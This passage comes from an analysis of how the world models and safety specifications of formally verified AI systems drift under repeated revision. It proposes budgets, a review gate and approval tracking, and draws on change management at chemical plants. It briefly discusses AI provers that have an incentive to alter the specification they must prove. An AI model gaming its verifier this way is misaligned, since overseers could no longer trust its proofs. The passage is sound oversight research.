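This evidence comes from programs and theorems, where researchers can compare the specification with a set of tests or a textbook statement. A world model of a fuel depot has no such reference, so its errors would probably be harder to find. But any AI agent that completes its task when the verifier accepts the result would have much the same incentive.

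Some recent systems keep the prover from changing what it has to prove. In *Turing Agent* (2026), one agent writes the formal theorem and its definitions. After a check of their meaning, these stay fixed while a different agent works on the proof. *DafnyPro* (2026) removes the annotations an AI model added to help with a proof and checks that the remaining program is identical to the original. The training set-up in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) requires the model to return the specification unchanged.

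But the statement should not be frozen permanently, because it is sometimes wrong. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements that had survived several rounds of an AI system judging its own work. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed increasingly drastic restructuring until a person found counterexamples. Repeated failure may therefore be a good reason for a prover to request a revision, but the prover should not have permission to make one.

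### Measuring drift in a probabilistic model

Many world models assign probabilities to outcomes instead of just listing what can happen, so the verifier proves that the chance of a violation is below some limit. A revision to these probabilities usually raises some and lowers others, which makes it hard to classify the new model as wider or narrower. Measuring how much the model has changed is more useful.

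One measure of the difference between two models is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If the distance is 0.0005, their probabilities for a violation, or for any other event, differ by at most 0.0005. This bound holds for a particular AI system running for a particular length of time.

Suppose the developer revises the model *n* times, and the distances between successive versions are *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on up to *d*ₙ. In the worst case, all the differences point the same way, so

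chance of violation under the original model ≤ chance under the latest model + *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ.

If the verifier has proved a limit of 0.001 under the latest model, and the developer has made ten revisions that each moved the model by at most 0.0005, the chance under the original model could be as high as 0.001 + 10 × 0.0005 = 0.006. That is six times the certified limit, although no single revision moved the model by more than half that limit.

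The calculation covers only changes to the model. If the developer has also loosened the specification, the 0.006 figure leaves out harmful events that no longer count as violations. To include them, the developer has to add the chance, under the latest model, that the system does something the original specification prohibited.

The distances also have to be recalculated whenever the AI system changes. Two versions of the model might disagree only about the effect of opening a particular valve. The distance between them is zero if the present AI system never opens that valve, but it could be large if the next AI system opens it every day. The distance also depends on the length of time considered. If two models can differ by 0.0005 in each day's operation, the difference over a year could reach about 0.18.

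Total variation distance can also be far too strict. If one model predicts that a tank will be at exactly 20.0°C and another predicts exactly 20.1°C, the distance between them is 1, the maximum, even if both temperatures are safe. In its 2024 call, ARIA suggested a measure that accounts for how far apart the predictions are, and it is funding a University of Pisa project on metrics for comparing systems. Such a measure would treat the two temperatures as close, but a small difference can still take a tank from just below its limit to just above it, so a short distance does not by itself guarantee a similar chance of a violation.

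When the developer can still run the original model, a more direct method is to run the current AI system in both models and compare the chances of a violation, much as nuclear companies run one risk model with and without a change. The summed distances are most useful when the original is too slow or awkward to run again.

### A gate for revisions

A gate could apply the methods of change review to the model and the specification. Before a revision takes effect, a program would work out which new courses of events the specification permits and which ones the model no longer includes. The answer would determine what happens next:

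| Revision | Does the old proof still hold? | What the gate requires |
|---|---|---|
| Provably equivalent to the old version | Yes | A record of the revision and the proof of equivalence |
| Tighter specification or wider model | Not necessarily | A new proof and a short review |
| Looser specification or narrower model | Yes | Approval by human reviewers |
| A mixture | Not necessarily | A new proof, and human approval of whatever became looser or narrower |
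| Impossible to compare | Unknown | Full human review |

A provably equivalent revision is a replacement in kind. For example, an engineer might reorganise the model so that it runs faster, and prove that it still allows exactly the same courses of events. Exempting such a revision from review would be safer than exempting like-for-like plant equipment, because the proof would not depend on a fitter's judgement. Small differences also can't accumulate, because if each of 1,000 versions is exactly equivalent to the one before, the last is exactly equivalent to the first.

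The exemption is still limited because an equivalence proof covers only what the model describes, and the model may leave out details, just as a pump's data sheet may leave out the size of its impeller. The proof should also cover both the present AI system and any other that the developer might later connect to the model.

A revision that tightens a specification should get at least a short review because extra rules can do harm. A rule against opening a drain valve might prevent a spill in normal operation but also stop the system from emptying a leaking tank. The reviewer should check that the system still has an action that is both permitted and safe in every situation the model includes.

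Reviewers of a looser specification would need examples as well as formulas. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ. For the third exemption in the fuel example, such a tool should compare the proposal with the original specification as well as the previous one. Its examples would then include a 400-tonne transfer into a tank that nobody had checked. For a narrower world model, reviewers would also need evidence that the deleted events cannot happen or are rare enough to ignore.

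The gate could also include a collection of bad controllers that every new version must reject. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a similar test for programming problems, in which researchers confirmed that their specifications rejected placeholder programs and programs altered to return constant or empty answers. A fuel depot's collection might include a controller that ignores the gauge and one that relies on it completely. If a new version accepts the second controller, someone has probably removed the possibility of a stuck gauge from the model. This test needs few resources and no human attention, but it catches only mistakes similar to those in the collection.

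Temporary exemptions would need an expiry date. The specification itself can include one, for example by permitting something only until 30 June, whereas a temporary clamp on a pipe stays until someone removes it. The developer should prove in advance that the system will also meet the stricter rule that returns on 1 July, so that the exemption doesn't expire while the system still depends on it.

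The gate would also keep a cumulative budget. Suppose the developer allows the distances between successive models to total at most 0.002 between full studies. Four revisions of 0.0005 would use up the budget, and the next would require a new study. Some revisions partly cancel out, so where possible the developer could measure the distance from the original model directly, which would often show that more of the budget remained. For the specification, the budget could limit the total chance that the system uses any of the exemptions.

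All these comparisons start from an original that may have been wrong or incomplete. Suppose the depot begins storing a fuel that gives off poisonous vapour. If neither the model nor the specification has ever included vapour, comparing versions won't reveal the problem. So from time to time a team should write a new specification without first looking at the current one, starting from the accidents that could happen at the site and working out what the AI system must never do. The differences between the two specifications would show what had gone missing and what nobody had thought of.

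The developer could schedule this study at least once a year, and hold an extra one when the budget runs out or after a serious incident. Run-time monitoring, which Ammann includes among the programme's aims, could also trigger a study. If a monitor records an event that is impossible under the model, either the instrument is faulty or the model is too narrow.

The same rules should apply to changes to the verifier. If someone adds an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof, more systems may pass even though the model and the specification have not changed. American nuclear regulators control changes to calculation methods for a similar reason.

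### Tracing what each approval depends on

Even careful reviewers may approve an exemption for a reason that later stops being true. The reviewers of the 5-tonne exemption assumed that nothing could enlarge an unchecked transfer. If they never wrote that assumption down, the reviewers of the next exemption would have had no way to know that the first one depended on it.

*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) suggests attaching to each piece of evidence in a safety case a list of everything used to produce it, with version numbers. If an analysis used version 1.0 of a design and the design is now at version 1.1, a program can flag the analysis as out of date.

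Jaradat and Graydon's example is software that estimates how much fuel a heavy vehicle has left. Running out is dangerous because the engine also powers the steering and brakes. Suppose an engineer simplifies the software by moving one component's tasks into another, and updates the part of the safety case that describes what those components do. The proposed program would then flag that a separate analysis, which showed that the software could not get stuck in an endless loop, had used the old design. It could also follow longer chains, such as from a test of one part's lifetime to a study of how parts fail, and then to a calculation of the risk of an accident. Jaradat and Graydon had not yet built or tested the method.

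For a verified AI system, the lists should cover human approvals as well as proofs. The old proof of *M* ⊆ *φ* remains valid after an exemption, so a program that tracked only proofs would find nothing to flag. If the approval of the 5-tonne exemption listed the rule on enlarging transfers as an input, the program would flag the approval as soon as someone proposed changing that rule.

Reviewers could also record what would change their minds. Bloomfield and colleagues call a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case a "defeater". It can be evidence that the claim is false or a reason the argument for it no longer works. For the exemption that lets the system enlarge a transfer, one defeater would be "No operator has checked this tank since the last transfer." The gate could search the new specification for any course of events that makes a recorded defeater true. It would have found the dangerous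 combination when checking the second exemption.

If the lists are too broad, the program will raise too many alarms. If they name the whole world model, for example, any change to it will flag every approval. Tracking the parts of a model separately, as Lynch suggests, would help. But lists that are too short will miss connections, and reviewers may not know which of their assumptions matter.

Someone outside the developer should also hold a copy of the baseline and the approvals, so that nobody can quietly rewrite them. The registry that Lee and colleagues propose for AI safety cases could hold that copy, since it would store approved versions where regulators and auditors could trace the changes between them.

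### How far the comparison with a plant holds

In some ways, a formal specification is easier to control than a chemical plant. A computer can confirm in seconds that the specification in use exactly matches the approved one, whereas the Grangemouth refinery's drawings showed a forged tee where the plant had a different fitting. A reviewer who checks the latest version against the original also considers all the revisions together, including combinations nobody had thought to look for, while chemical engineers have to search hundreds of separate files for such combinations.

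This precision applies only to the model. Pumps at the fuel depot will wear and staff will leave, whether or not anyone revises the model. Even if the gate worked perfectly, the depot could gradually become less like its model, so the site would still need walk-rounds, inspections and studies of creeping change.

Speed is a bigger difference. A plant might make a few hundred changes a year, but AI agents could propose that many revisions in a day. Suppose they propose 200, and each one that needs human approval takes two hours to review. If the agents can prove that 95 per cent are equivalent to the old version, the other ten take 20 hours, or about a day's work for three reviewers. If they can prove it for only 80 per cent, the other 40 take 80 hours, and the site needs ten reviewers. A developer short of reviewers could collect the looser revisions into a weekly batch, which would slow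 the agents down but let the reviewers see how the revisions interact. An agent would gain nothing by splitting a large loosening into many small ones, because the gate compares the result with the baseline.

Some models change without anyone proposing a revision. Dougherty passed on a concern about models that use live data, such as the current inflation rate, since nobody saves a new version each time the rate changes. Safe operating limits suggest a solution. The developer can prove that the system is safe for every inflation rate between 0 and 10 per cent, let the rate change within that range, and require a review if it goes outside. This proof will be harder than one for a single rate, and the system may have to act more cautiously.

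Reviewers may also not understand what they are approving. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, the median specification was 16 lines long in a collection of mostly textbook-style programs and 117 lines in one based on real software. A specification for a fuel depot or a power grid could be far longer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, also found that automatic translations from plain language into formal language usually followed the formal language's rules but often got the meaning wrong.

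AI systems could help by explaining revisions in plain language, but the evidence on AI reviewers is mixed. AI review missed the false statements in *AI4SLT*. In *AxDafny*, by contrast, an AI reviewer flagged 14 of the 250 hand-reviewed specifications as not matching the original problems. Using both human and AI reviewers seems sensible, provided the AI reviewer is not the system that proposed the revision. If human reviewers often miss harmful exemptions that the site plants as a test, the developer should simplify the specification or make fewer revisions.

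The hardest case for the gate is a new model that is better than the old one. Chemical engineers don't usually discover that they were wrong about the laws governing their plant, but a developer may well find that its original world model was wrong. Suppose the first model assumed that gauges stick once in 10,000 transfers, and careful records now show that they stick once in 1,000. Correcting the figure makes the model more realistic and the proof harder to complete, but it uses as much of the budget as an error of the same size would. A developer could therefore keep a model it knows is wrong because it has no budget left to correct it.

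One remedy is to count a revision against the budget only if it lowers the calculated chance of a violation. The correction to the gauges would then use none of the budget. A revision that lowered the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would use some even if it was accurate, so the developer also needs a way to replace the baseline. It could do this after a full study of the hazards, using data that played no part in building the new model. People who want the next system approved should not make that decision.

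Replacing the baseline too often would let small changes accumulate unnoticed. The gate should therefore keep every earlier baseline and test each new system against both the first and the latest. A system that fails against the first may still be safe if the model in the first baseline was wrong, but someone should have to identify the mistake and show evidence for it before the system runs.
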